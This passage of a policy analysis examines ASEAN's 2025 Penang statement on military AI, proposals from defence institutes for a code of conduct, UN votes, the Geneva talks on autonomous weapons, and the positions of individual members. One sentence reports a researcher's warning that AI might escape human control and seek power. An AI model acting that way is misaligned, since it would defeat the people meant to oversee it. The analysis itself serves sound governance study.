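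The commitments run to about 185 words, and more than half of them concern building AI capability through training, technical assistance, joint research and "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". This need not conflict with restraint, because an army that does not understand its software cannot use it responsibly, and the poorer members have good reason to fear being left behind. But technology transfer that narrows the gap between members can also contribute to the arms race the ministers warned about, and they did not explain how they would distinguish one effect from the other.

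One clause is worded like a rule. The ministers committed themselves to promote responsible use "and ensuring that accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". The faulty grammar makes it unclear whether they firmly undertook to ensure this or only to promote it, which would leave the clause as loose as the rest of the statement.

If an army launches a loitering munition and its software targets a clinic, the government cannot excuse itself under the Penang rule by claiming that the machine made the choice. But the rule does not settle whether the soldier who launched the munition, the commander who ordered the launch or the official who bought a system that could not recognise a clinic is to blame. It also does not require the army to keep records that would show what happened, or prohibit weapons that choose their own targets.

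International law already holds states responsible for what their armed forces do, whatever equipment they use, so the clause adds little legally. It has some political value, because a government that blamed its software would contradict its own defence minister.

### What the ministers left out

The statement does not define AI or mention autonomous weapons. It bans no system or use, not even one that Southeast Asian governments could have renounced without giving up anything they had. Three months earlier, the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The ASEAN statement does not include this principle, although no ASEAN member has nuclear weapons.

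Members do not have to report what they have done to carry out the Penang statement, no office is responsible for asking them, and the ministers set no date for reviewing the text. ASEAN's other voluntary texts have somewhat stronger follow-up. Navy chiefs report on the maritime guidelines, and the cyber checklist names the ministries that should act on each norm. An ASEAN army could secretly deploy a drone that chooses its own targets and still comply with the Penang statement, provided that the army obeyed the laws of war and did not shift responsibility to the drone.

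The ministers can follow up on a proposal when they want to, as they did with another subject from the same retreat. Singapore and Thailand brought a discussion paper on protecting undersea cables and pipelines, as Singapore's Ministry of Defence recorded in *Singapore Affirms Commitment to Regional Cooperation* (2025). Eight months later the ministers adopted a concept paper with guiding principles on the subject, but they adopted nothing comparable on AI.

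### The foreign ministers went further

On 9 July 2025, ASEAN's foreign ministers welcomed the Penang statement without comment in the communiqué of their annual meeting (ASEAN (2025)). In a separate paragraph, they used much stronger language about autonomous weapons. They expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of such weapons to armed groups, and they stressed the importance of dialogue towards a "robust, future-proof, and legally-binding instrument".

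The two passages are compatible, because a government can share maintenance software with its neighbours and also want a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets. Still, the same governments put "legally-binding" into a text on autonomous weapons less than five months after their defence ministers issued a statement that did not mention them. One likely reason is that foreign ministries handle the UN negotiations, where most members have supported work on such rules, while defence ministries buy the equipment.

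The foreign ministers' sentence also commits ASEAN to less than it appears to. It supports dialogue towards an instrument but gives no date or content, and the dialogue is mainly taking place outside the region. Still, it shows that ASEAN's members can agree by consensus to the words "legally-binding" on this subject, at least when the rules would be global and some way off.

### A code of conduct, from the defence institutes

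The most ambitious proposals came from the militaries' own researchers. The Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), which links the think tanks and staff colleges that advise the region's armed forces, met in Thailand from 26 to 29 August 2025 to discuss AI. Nine countries took part. Cambodia, which had been fighting Thailand a month earlier, is not listed among them. The meeting was nominally unofficial, but eight of the twelve presenters held military rank.

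NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) sets out what each institute wanted. An Indonesian brigadier general, Tarsisius Yoga Pranoto, proposed a permanent working group on AI under the defence ministers and a code with ethical principles, "usage limitations" and accountability procedures. Indonesia's defence university asked for a "binding document" with operational limits. Malaysia's defence institute wanted common guidelines first and binding regional policies in the long term. Vietnam's presenter wanted a code that would provide "a legal foundation" for military AI.

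Others were more cautious. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman of Singapore called the military adoption of AI unstoppable and suggested that armed forces start with uses outside combat. He also wanted defence officials to talk to ASEAN's civilian working group on AI, which belongs to a separate, economic branch. Myanmar's presenter, Brigadier General Win Bo, observed that consensus and non-interference preserve unity but can cause delays. Adam Leong Kok Wey, a Malaysian professor, warned that AI might escape human control and seek power. He wanted ASEAN's Cyber Defence Network to write rules that keep humans in charge, and also to coordinate offensive operations.

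Brunei's presenter, Siti Nurnabilah Haji Abd Rahman, criticised the Penang statement for lacking comprehensive safeguards, but also credited it with more than it contains. She said it underscored transparency and "human-in-the-loop" oversight, which normally means that a person must approve each decision. Neither term appears in the statement. If a defence ministry researcher could read human approval into the text six months after its adoption, officers across ten armed forces may also be interpreting it differently.

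The meeting agreed on five recommendations. The ministers should develop a Code of Responsible Military AI and a companion code of practice, work more closely with companies and outside partners, bring AI into joint projects, and write a long-term roadmap. They could also look into a regional centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats. The recommendations leave out the word "binding", the limits on use and the permanent working group. Although the researchers were only advising, they softened their proposals much as ministers would have. Even so, a code on military AI, which would presumably state what armed forces should and should not do, would go well beyond the Penang statement.

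The chairman sent the report to the ministers through their senior officials. When the ministers met two months later, they praised the network's contributions in general terms and did not mention the code.

### No second statement in Kuala Lumpur

The published texts do not show that the defence ministers adopted another AI text at their October 2025 meetings in Kuala Lumpur, although press coverage suggests they did. The eleven ministers' declaration of 31 October, reproduced by ADMM (2025), only welcomes the statement of 26 February, and none of the adopted papers that Malay Mail (2025) named that week was on AI. Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, had told reporters beforehand that the meetings would adopt a joint statement on AI in defence, and The Star put this in a headline. He was probably counting the initiatives of the whole year, since he described the total as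 a record for a single year.

The declaration still matters because it extended support for the Penang statement to all eleven ASEAN members, including Timor-Leste, which had joined five days earlier. It also matters because it contains the ministers' summary of their own statement. They wrote that it "promotes collaboration to enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" and shows their readiness to deal with non-traditional security challenges. They left out responsible use, human control and the rule about machines.

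The ministers also adopted guidelines and a roadmap for the Cyber Defence Network, one of the bodies through which they had promised to build knowledge of AI. This may prove to be the most practical result of the Penang meeting, though the declaration describes the roadmap as a plan for cyber defence and does not connect it to AI.

The next day the ministers met their eight partners. The resulting *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus* (2025) does not mention AI. It marked the forum's fifteenth anniversary and was general throughout, so the omission does not necessarily reflect a disagreement. But the omission means that China, the United States and the other partners have not endorsed the Penang statement in the forum where ASEAN meant to pursue it. The ministers describe the partners' cooperation in the working groups as "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding and resource-efficient".

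Those seven working groups also limit what the Penang promise can achieve. They work on disaster relief, maritime security, military medicine, counter-terrorism, peacekeeping, mine clearance and cyber security. None covers targeting or buying weapons, so they will tend to deal with AI in its least dangerous forms. In November 2025, for instance, ASEAN's army chiefs mentioned AI as a way to make disaster relief faster and more accurate (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2025).

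### A quiet 2026

The Philippines took over as chair and listed AI among its key areas for defence, along with maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). This has produced little so far. At their Cebu summit in May, ASEAN's leaders issued a statement that presents AI as a tool for small businesses and health services but does not mention it in the paragraph on defence cooperation.

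Autonomous weapons came up in the wider ASEAN Regional Forum when the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt addressed its meeting on non-proliferation and disarmament. His remarks, published as *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium* (Kmentt, 2026), described a series of General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, the latest of which called on the expert group in Geneva to finish drafting elements of an instrument. The forum's ministers met in Manila on 23 July, and the disarmament passage of the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026) covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not autonomous ones. The ministers' review of security issues mentions AI only as a complication for the security of computer networks.

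ASEAN's own foreign ministers had met two days earlier. They discussed how to strengthen ASEAN's capacity to respond to developments in areas such as AI and supply chains, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *59th ASEAN Foreign Ministers' Meeting and Related Meetings* (2026). The Centre for International Law lists ten documents from that week's meetings, including the ministers' joint communiqué, and none has AI in its title.

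The defence ministers met in Cebu on 28 October 2026, and with their partners the next day. Bernama reported in *Philippines Finalises Asean 2026 Defence Initiatives* (2026) that officials had spent months preparing a joint declaration and a statement for these meetings. Accounts of the meetings do not point to a new text on AI. Angeles (2026) reported in *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* that the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro Jr., urged ASEAN and its partners to uphold international law and strengthen defence cooperation. China attended at attaché level.

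US defence secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a US-ASEAN defence framework with better maritime awareness and closer naval coordination, as CNA reported in *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (2026). Washington has not yet given details. Malaysia and Thailand welcomed the idea, though Thailand warned that it should not deepen divisions in the region. Indonesia has not publicly responded. Gregory Poling, an American analyst, expects the framework to tie together existing training, capacity-building and arms transfer programmes, according to Cepeda (2026) in *Singapore to steer 'mutually beneficial' US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*.

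If Poling is right, the framework could affect military AI in Southeast Asia more than the Penang statement does. Surveillance systems that sort ships by behaviour, and the training to use them, would come with an American supplier's conditions, which could bind the buyer. Singapore will have to steer the proposal in 2027. Its defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, took over the chair in Cebu and spoke of building "an overlapping network of bilateral and plurilateral ties", as AsiaOne reported in *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). He did not mention AI in the remarks it quoted.

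### Civilian AI

ASEAN has produced more on civilian AI, though this work is voluntary too. Its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024, offers organisations principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability, and suggests how to supervise AI systems inside a company. The defence ministers welcomed the guide, although it was written for commercial and other non-military uses and does not address their own forces. ASEAN has since added a roadmap for responsible AI and, in 2025, a network on AI safety for sharing expertise among members. The defence institutes want to apply the guide's principles to the armed forces, but the principles would need adapting. For example, few armies would explain a targeting system to a neighbour the way a bank can reasonably explain its software's decision to a customer.

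### The five tests

| Test | The Penang statement | The code proposed by the defence institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | No | Undecided. Two institutes asked for binding rules, but the joint recommendation did not |
| Is it precise? | Hardly. One clause has the form of a rule, and the text defines no terms | Unknown. One Indonesian proposal included limits on use |
| Who checks? | Nobody, and no member has to report | The joint recommendations name nobody, though Thailand's institute wanted monitoring |
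| What follows a breach? | Nothing | The joint recommendations propose no consequences |
| Have the states that matter most accepted it? | Partly. All eleven members support it, but the eight partners have not endorsed it as a group | No. The ministers have not taken it up |

The Penang statement does worse on these tests than the cyberspace norms, which at least have the support of the whole General Assembly. It is also much newer, and ASEAN took six years to turn its endorsement of the norms into a checklist, so twenty-one months without a follow-up do not prove that the statement will produce nothing. But the officials who wrote the checklist had eleven norms that they could break into steps, while the Penang statement has only one such clause. Officials could still use it, for example by recommending that armed forces record who authorised each launch and preserve the software's logs.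 Such records might have helped investigators on the Thai-Cambodian border, who had only wreckage and intercepted radio traffic as evidence.

The current cycle of the ADMM-Plus working groups ends in 2027, under Singapore's chairmanship. The ministers can then create a group for AI or leave the subject with groups set up for other purposes.

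## Where the eleven governments stand on binding rules for military AI

A joint ASEAN rule on military AI needs the agreement of all eleven governments, so it can be only as strict as the most reluctant of them will accept. The defence ministers' 2025 statement does little to show which government that is, because it required almost nothing of any of them. Their UN votes, the voluntary documents they have endorsed, the treaties they have joined and the weapons they buy are better evidence.

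### What Geneva decided in November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention contains few rules about particular weapons. Those are in its protocols, and each party chooses which to accept. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, which armies had developed but hardly used. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons hope to add a protocol of the same kind.

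The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, as ASEAN's eleven members do. When its expert group met in March 2026, more than 40 states wanted to start negotiating from the group's draft text, and more than 70 did by the end of the week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The agreed text defines lethal autonomous weapons, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

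The parties then held their five-yearly review conference, which ran into the early hours of 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that they "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to American and Russian opposition.

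An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration that binds nobody. Campaigners therefore called the mandate watered-down, with some justification. The new mandate still goes further than the expert group's old one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. Thoni expects the new talks to separate weapons that the laws of war already forbid from weapons that states could regulate. Any of the 128 parties can block the result.

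### Fewer endorsements for voluntary rules

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, cover more than the Geneva talks do, including software that does not fire weapons. The summits' outcome documents are voluntary. More than 50 countries endorsed the first, the Call to Action, in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the second, the Blueprint for Action, in Seoul in 2024.

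Eighty-five states attended the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but only 40 had endorsed its Pathways to Action three weeks later, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 document, and the United States also endorsed the 2024 one, but neither endorsed the 2026 one.

The A Coruña document also had less content, leaving out three of the five core recommendations made by an expert commission set up after the first summit. The three were a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help countries build their skills. RSIS thinks governments were wary of paying for new institutions. The summit ended with no sign that a fourth would follow.

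ASEAN's governments were never central to the REAIM process. By January 2025 only Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore had endorsed its Blueprint for Action, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). Singapore was also one of five co-hosts and held the consultation for Asia in 2024.

The United States launched a separate voluntary text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its endorsers promise, among other things, to train the people who use military AI, test systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, and Singapore was the only one from ASEAN.

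### Easy votes and harder memberships

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, in December 2023 and a second with the same title a year later. On 24 December 2024 it also adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which covers military AI in general. None of the three is legally binding. The roll calls show how each government voted.

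| Member | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Military AI, 2024 | REAIM Blueprint, by January 2025 | US-led declaration, by late 2024 | Party to the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cambodia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Laos | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
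| Myanmar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thailand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Timor-Leste | Did not vote | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Signed in 1981, never ratified |

No ASEAN government voted against or abstained on any of the three resolutions. This is impressive unity for a group that could not agree on a communiqué in 2012, but the resolutions required little of the members. The 2023 resolution had the Secretary-General collect governments' views and put the subject on the next year's agenda. The 2024 resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended. Neither limited how many autonomous weapons a government could buy. The United States also voted for all three, so a "yes" was not a commitment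 to a treaty.

Later resolutions have gone a little further. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign was disappointed that the text provided for no further consultations in New York. The next resolution won 163 votes, according to the title of the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

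Membership of the CCW divides ASEAN much more than the votes do. Only Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore, which joined in 2023, are parties. The other seven, including Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, can attend and speak at the Geneva meetings as observers, but they cannot block a decision, and a new protocol would not bind them unless they joined the convention. All eight ADMM-Plus partners are parties, so China, Russia and the United States can each veto the global rules.

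Cambodia is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and Thailand is not. This could matter on their border, where both armies appear to have used armed drones in 2025. A CCW protocol generally binds the states that accept it only in their relations with each other and with outsiders that also accept and apply its rules. If talks in Geneva produced a new protocol and Cambodia ratified it, the protocol would not protect Cambodian soldiers and might not protect Thai soldiers either.

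ASEAN's members have also supported a binding treaty as part of larger groups. All eleven belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members in the CCW have called for one since 2018, and ASEAN's foreign ministers used the words "legally-binding" in July 2025. A government can accept a group text without strongly supporting what it says. Campaigners' 2020 list of thirty governments that wanted an outright ban included no ASEAN member.

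### The Philippines: a treaty supporter with an ally and a frontline

The Philippines has done more than any other ASEAN member to promote a treaty on autonomous weapons. It was the only ASEAN member among the more than forty sponsors of the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, listed in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). It was also one of the 21 governments that tabled the original draft of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which later had about thirty sponsors, none of them from elsewhere in ASEAN. In Geneva it joined a group of mostly Latin American and African governments that proposed a draft protocol in 2023, and that December it hosted a meeting in Manila on the region's views of autonomous weapons.

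Manila also sponsored the 2024 resolution on military AI. Mapula, speaking for the Philippine mission to the UN, mentioned this sponsorship at an informal meeting of Security Council members and said AI has "profound implications for international peace and security" (Mapula, 2025, *Arria-Formula Meeting on "Harnessing Safe, Inclusive, Trustworthy AI"*).

The Philippine armed forces have good reasons to want uncrewed weapons. They have far fewer ships than the Chinese coast guard and navy they face, and a cheap drone boat can watch a reef without putting sailors within range of a water cannon. The United States has already given the Philippines some small uncrewed boats as military aid, and Philippine personnel demonstrated one to the US defence secretary on Palawan in November 2024. The air force flies Israeli Hermes surveillance drones.

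The Philippines supports a treaty and has good reason to draft its definitions carefully because of its most powerful new weapon, the BrahMos anti-ship missile. It ordered the missiles from India in 2022 for about $375 million, received the first in April 2024, and has a battery facing the South China Sea. A crew launches the missile at a ship whose position it knows, and near the end of the flight the missile's radar searches for the target and homes in on it. Most governments would call this an ordinary guided missile because a person chose the target. But if several ships were close together, the radar might lock on to a different one, so a carelessly drafted ban on weapons that select their own targets could cover the BrahMos.

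American weapons in the Philippines are another difficulty. The US Army brought a Typhon missile launcher there for an exercise in April 2024 and kept it in the country afterwards, and American forces may use nine Philippine bases. A promise about the Philippines' own weapons would not cover American ones. A promise about all weapons in Philippine territory, like the one in the 1995 nuclear treaty, would require US cooperation.

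Washington has become less likely to cooperate. In 2024 it was one of the 22 governments, alongside the Philippines and Singapore, that proposed the UN General Assembly's draft *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A year later it opposed the follow-up resolution, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5 with five abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The Philippines still supports a treaty, but it now openly disagrees with the ally it depends on at sea.

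China's position does little to reassure the Philippines. Chinese diplomats have said since 2018 that they would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but they define these so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. One of their criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A treaty on those terms would not restrict China's drone fleet. A stricter treaty that the Philippines joined and China did not would restrain only the weaker side in the South China Sea.

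### Singapore: rules its engineers can apply

Singapore has the most advanced armed forces in ASEAN and uses more AI than its neighbours. It expects about a third fewer conscripts by 2030 because of its low birth rate, so it is replacing people with machines where it can. Its navy began patrolling the Singapore Strait with uncrewed vessels in early 2025. Its forces have used software during exercises in the United States to help match targets with the weapons best placed to hit them. In 2022 it created a fourth military service for digital and intelligence work.

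Singapore also began writing rules early. In 2021 its defence ministry published principles stating that military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. These are similar in spirit to the REAIM documents, so Singapore's endorsement of the 2024 Blueprint and the American declaration was unsurprising.

Singapore sponsored the 2024 resolution on military AI, which covers the whole field and encourages states to discuss it. It did not sponsor the 2023 or 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons, which point towards a treaty, although it voted for the 2023 one. This does not mean it is hostile to law. It joined the CCW in 2023, when the convention's main unfinished business was autonomous weapons, and it accepted the foreign ministers' wording on a binding instrument.

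Singapore probably wants rules that its engineers can turn into tests and procedures. For example, they can apply the principle that a system should be robust by testing the software against bad weather, damaged sensors and false signals before it is used with a weapon. Singapore can do this because its own defence laboratories and a local manufacturer, ST Engineering, produce much of its software, even though it buys fighters from the United States, submarines from Germany and drones from Israel.

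Critics can fairly object that a government that writes, applies and checks its own principles is accountable only to itself. Singapore's principles give Malaysia no right to see a test result. Singapore would be reluctant to grant that right, because it relies on better technology to make up for its small size, and an inspector who learned how its software chose targets would also learn how to deceive that software. Its reluctance is more likely to be about inspection than about whether a text is legally binding.

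RSIS, which is based in Singapore, thought the country was well placed to lead the region on military AI and expected its first task to be persuading more neighbours to endorse the Blueprint. Fewer countries gave their endorsement at A Coruña, and neither Washington nor Beijing was among them, which suggests that this route has since become harder.

### Indonesia: binding law in principle, many suppliers in practice

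Unlike Singapore, Indonesia has long argued for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, often on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose disarmament work at the UN it coordinates. But it had not endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025, and it did not join the American declaration. It is not a party to the CCW, so it has no vote in the forum where it is asking for a treaty.

The Non-Aligned Movement generally prefers universal law, which binds strong and weak states alike, to voluntary codes that a few advanced countries write and others sign. It also distrusts controls that would keep developing countries from acquiring technology. Indonesia can therefore want a ban on certain weapons and the freedom to buy or build the rest without contradicting itself. In line with the preference for law over voluntary codes, its defence university asked for a binding document at the 2025 meeting of ASEAN's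 defence institutes.

Indonesia's purchases suggest it might find such a document hard to apply. It has bought armed CH-4 drones from China and ordered twelve Anka drones from Türkiye for about $300 million. In February 2025 the Turkish company Baykar and an Indonesian partner, Republikorp, agreed to build drones in Indonesia, with plans for 60 TB3s and nine of the larger Akinci. Indonesia has also ordered 42 Rafale fighters from France. It spreads its purchases so that no single country can cut off its arms supply, as the United States did with an embargo over East Timor.

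This policy protects Indonesia's independence but increases the number of foreign companies whose software it would need to understand. Local production may help if it includes access to the code. If the factory only assembles parts around sealed electronics, Indonesian officers will know little more about the drone's behaviour than any other customer.

### What a buyer can promise

Most ASEAN members buy their advanced weapons abroad, and their suppliers disagree about autonomous weapons. Their positions can be compared using the UN roll-call votes of 2023 and 2024.

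| Supplier | Examples of what Southeast Asian forces have acquired | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Military AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fighters for Singapore and Thailand, uncrewed boats for the Philippines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Fighters for Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Light fighters and trainers for Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
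| Israel | Drones for the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Türkiye | Drones for Indonesia and Malaysia | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| China | Armed drones for Indonesia and Myanmar | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| India | Anti-ship missiles for the Philippines | No | Abstained | Yes |
| Russia | Fighters for Myanmar and Vietnam | No | No | No |

Israel, Türkiye and China, which sell the region many of its larger drones, abstained on both UN resolutions about autonomous weapons. A government that wants to avoid commitments on autonomy is unlikely to make its exporters install limits that customers in Indonesia or the Philippines would like, although the votes themselves don't determine what companies build into their products.

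Suppose Malaysia bought loitering munitions and promised its neighbours that a person would approve every attack. It could put that rule in its manuals and punish officers who broke it, without the supplier's help. To promise that the munition could not attack without approval, it would need to know what the software does when the radio link fails. Perhaps only the manufacturer knows that, and a later update could change the software's behaviour. To prove to a neighbour that an operator had approved a particular strike, Malaysia would need stored records from the weapon or its control station that it could read and was free to share. Supplier contracts often forbid customers to reveal such technical details.

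A buyer could deal with much of this by demanding access to records and notice of software changes in the contract. Singapore could probably insist on such terms. Laos or Timor-Leste, with small orders and few engineers, would have to accept what the seller offered.

Legal reviews of new weapons under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions face a similar problem, as RSIS notes that only a few countries have the capacity to carry them out. AI makes these reviews harder because it cannot be counted like a missile, and because armed forces have no incentive to let outsiders examine the data a system depends on. A poorer ASEAN member could sign a commitment to review its military AI and then lack the capacity to do so.

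Some members are reducing their dependence on foreign suppliers. Thailand used domestically built drones against Cambodia, and Vietnam's state-owned Viettel has displayed its own loitering munitions at arms fairs in Hanoi. A government that makes its own weapons can see how they work and change them, so it can commit to more, but it also acquires an industry that will lobby against limits. No armed force in the region publishes a full list of which of its systems can select targets, so outsiders cannot say how many of them already have autonomous weapons.

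### Myanmar, and the limits of a "yes"

Myanmar's "yes" votes in the UN roll calls are the least reliable guide to a government's position among the eleven. The ambassador loyal to the overthrown government still held the country's seat in New York, so the generals did not cast those votes. But Myanmar's military takes part in ASEAN's defence meetings, where a statement or treaty would need its consent. It is fighting a civil war with Chinese and Russian equipment, and its opponents also use large numbers of cheap drones. Russia, one of its main suppliers, voted against all three resolutions.

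Myanmar's generals joined the Penang statement, but they would have strong reasons to refuse a text that let outsiders examine a strike. They might more easily accept a regional rule limited to wars between states, but that rule would not cover Myanmar's civil war, the war in which people in Southeast Asia are most likely to be killed by a drone.

Thailand's position may also have changed. It voted for all three resolutions before its army used drones against Cambodia in July and December 2025. Governments that have just used a weapon with some success tend to value it more. But Thailand complains about Cambodian drones, so it might welcome a rule requiring both armies to keep records of their strikes, as long as Cambodia had to open its records first or at the same time.

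The governments are therefore reluctant for different reasons. Singapore has secrets to protect, Myanmar's military wants to avoid scrutiny of its war, and the Philippines would worry about giving up weapons that China keeps. Indonesia would want a rule that did not cut off access to technology. A text that removed one government's objection could easily create another's. For example, a rule that covered the conduct of armies but not their software might satisfy Singapore, but it would give Myanmar's generals more to fear.

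## What the cases have in common and where they differ

ASEAN's members had different reasons for caution in earlier negotiations too, but in 1995 they still agreed on strict rules for nuclear weapons in the Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty. No other commitment on weapons or conflict in the region has been as strict. The South China Sea Code has no final text to judge, but the five tests give these results for ten other commitments.

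| Commitment | Is it law? | Is it precise? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? | Have the states that matter most accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 Treaty of Amity | Yes | Partly | Nobody | A recommendation, if the accused state agrees to the procedure | Yes |
| 1995 nuclear treaty, for members | Yes | Mostly | The IAEA, and inspectors on a complaint | A finding, by vote if necessary, then measures the ministers choose | Yes |
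| Its Protocol, for the nuclear powers | For none of them yet | Partly | Nobody has a right to inspect | A special meeting | No |
| 2002 South China Sea Declaration | No | Only on empty reefs | Nobody | Nothing | Yes |
| 2002 haze agreement | Yes | Barely | Satellites, but nobody rules on the data | Consultation | Yes, late |
| UN cyber norms, adopted in 2018 | No | Partly | Nobody | Nothing | Yes |
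| 2018 and 2019 encounter guidelines | No | Partly | Navy chiefs report on the maritime text | Nothing | Partly |
| 2021 Five-Point Consensus on Myanmar | No | Partly | The leaders, at summits | Loss of political seats | Only briefly, in Myanmar's case |
| 2025 Thai-Cambodian accord and ceasefire | Arguable | Partly | Unarmed observers | Nothing in the texts | Yes |
| 2025 Penang statement on AI | No | Hardly | Nobody | Nothing | Partly |

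The cases' legal status is a poor guide to their other features. Three of the ten are clearly law, but two of those three have no procedure for establishing a breach if the accused government objects. ASEAN imposed its only real penalty over a text with no legal force. The only ASEAN observers stationed between two members work under agreements whose legal status is debatable.

Outside powers have fully accepted three of the commitments: the Treaty of Amity, the 2002 Declaration and the cyber norms. None of them makes anyone responsible for checking compliance. The Treaty of Amity is still attracting members, and seven European countries have joined it, according to Millenas's *ASEAN draws 7 European partners to peace pact* (2026).

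Four factors could plausibly explain why the 1995 treaty came out so much stronger than the rest: the consensus rule, how much members had to give up, the interests of outside powers, and how easily others can check compliance. Each explanation fits some of the cases but not all.

### The consensus rule

Consensus is the most familiar explanation for ASEAN's weak texts, and the South China Sea case supports it. In July 2012 most members would have accepted some compromise wording on the dispute, but Cambodia rejected it, and the foreign ministers issued no communiqué. China can also block any clause it dislikes in the Code of Conduct.

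The 1995 treaty is evidence against this explanation. All ten signatories had to agree to its text, which lets two thirds of the parties overrule the rest.

ASEAN's leaders later signed another binding treaty on a security matter, the Convention on Counter Terrorism, in Cebu on 13 January 2007. It took effect in May 2011, after six members had ratified it, and all ten members at the time had ratified it by January 2013, according to the Centre for International Law's *2007 ASEAN Convention on Counter Terrorism* (2007). Singapore ratified it within ten months, while Malaysia took six years.

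The convention takes its list of offences from fourteen existing global treaties and protocols, so ASEAN's members did not have to agree on a definition of terrorism. Under ASEAN's published text, a government that finds a suspect on its territory has a strict duty to extradite him or send the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". The other provisions are much less strict. Parties carry out their duties consistently with non-interference, ASEAN's own bodies monitor the convention, and governments settle disputes by negotiation, so consensus produced a treaty that is binding but not enforceable.

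The digital economy agreement of November 2026 is another example, though it concerns commerce. Ariffin's *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* (2026) describes it as the first legally binding agreement of its kind to cover the whole region. It deals with AI, data flows and cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *ASEAN Signs Digital Pact as Wong Urges Payment and Energy Links* (2026). ASEAN's members can evidently agree by consensus on binding rules that mention AI, at least when the subject is trade.

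The best test of the consensus rule comes from outside Southeast Asia. The parties to the CCW, who also decide by consensus, opened their first review conference in Vienna in September 1995 with both blinding lasers and landmines on the agenda. In October they banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. They deadlocked on anti-personnel mines, and in May 1996 they settled for restrictions that campaigners thought far too weak. The same governments used the same decision rule in both negotiations, so the rule cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

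Supporters of a full mine ban then left the consensus forum. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban treaty in Ottawa by the end of 1997. Governments negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and a treaty followed in 2008.

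The treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions go well beyond what consensus in the CCW would have allowed. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members belong to the mine ban (Laos, Myanmar, Singapore and Vietnam do not), but only Laos and the Philippines have ratified the treaty on cluster munitions. States that leave a consensus forum can agree on stronger terms, but the states with the most weapons may stay out of the treaty.

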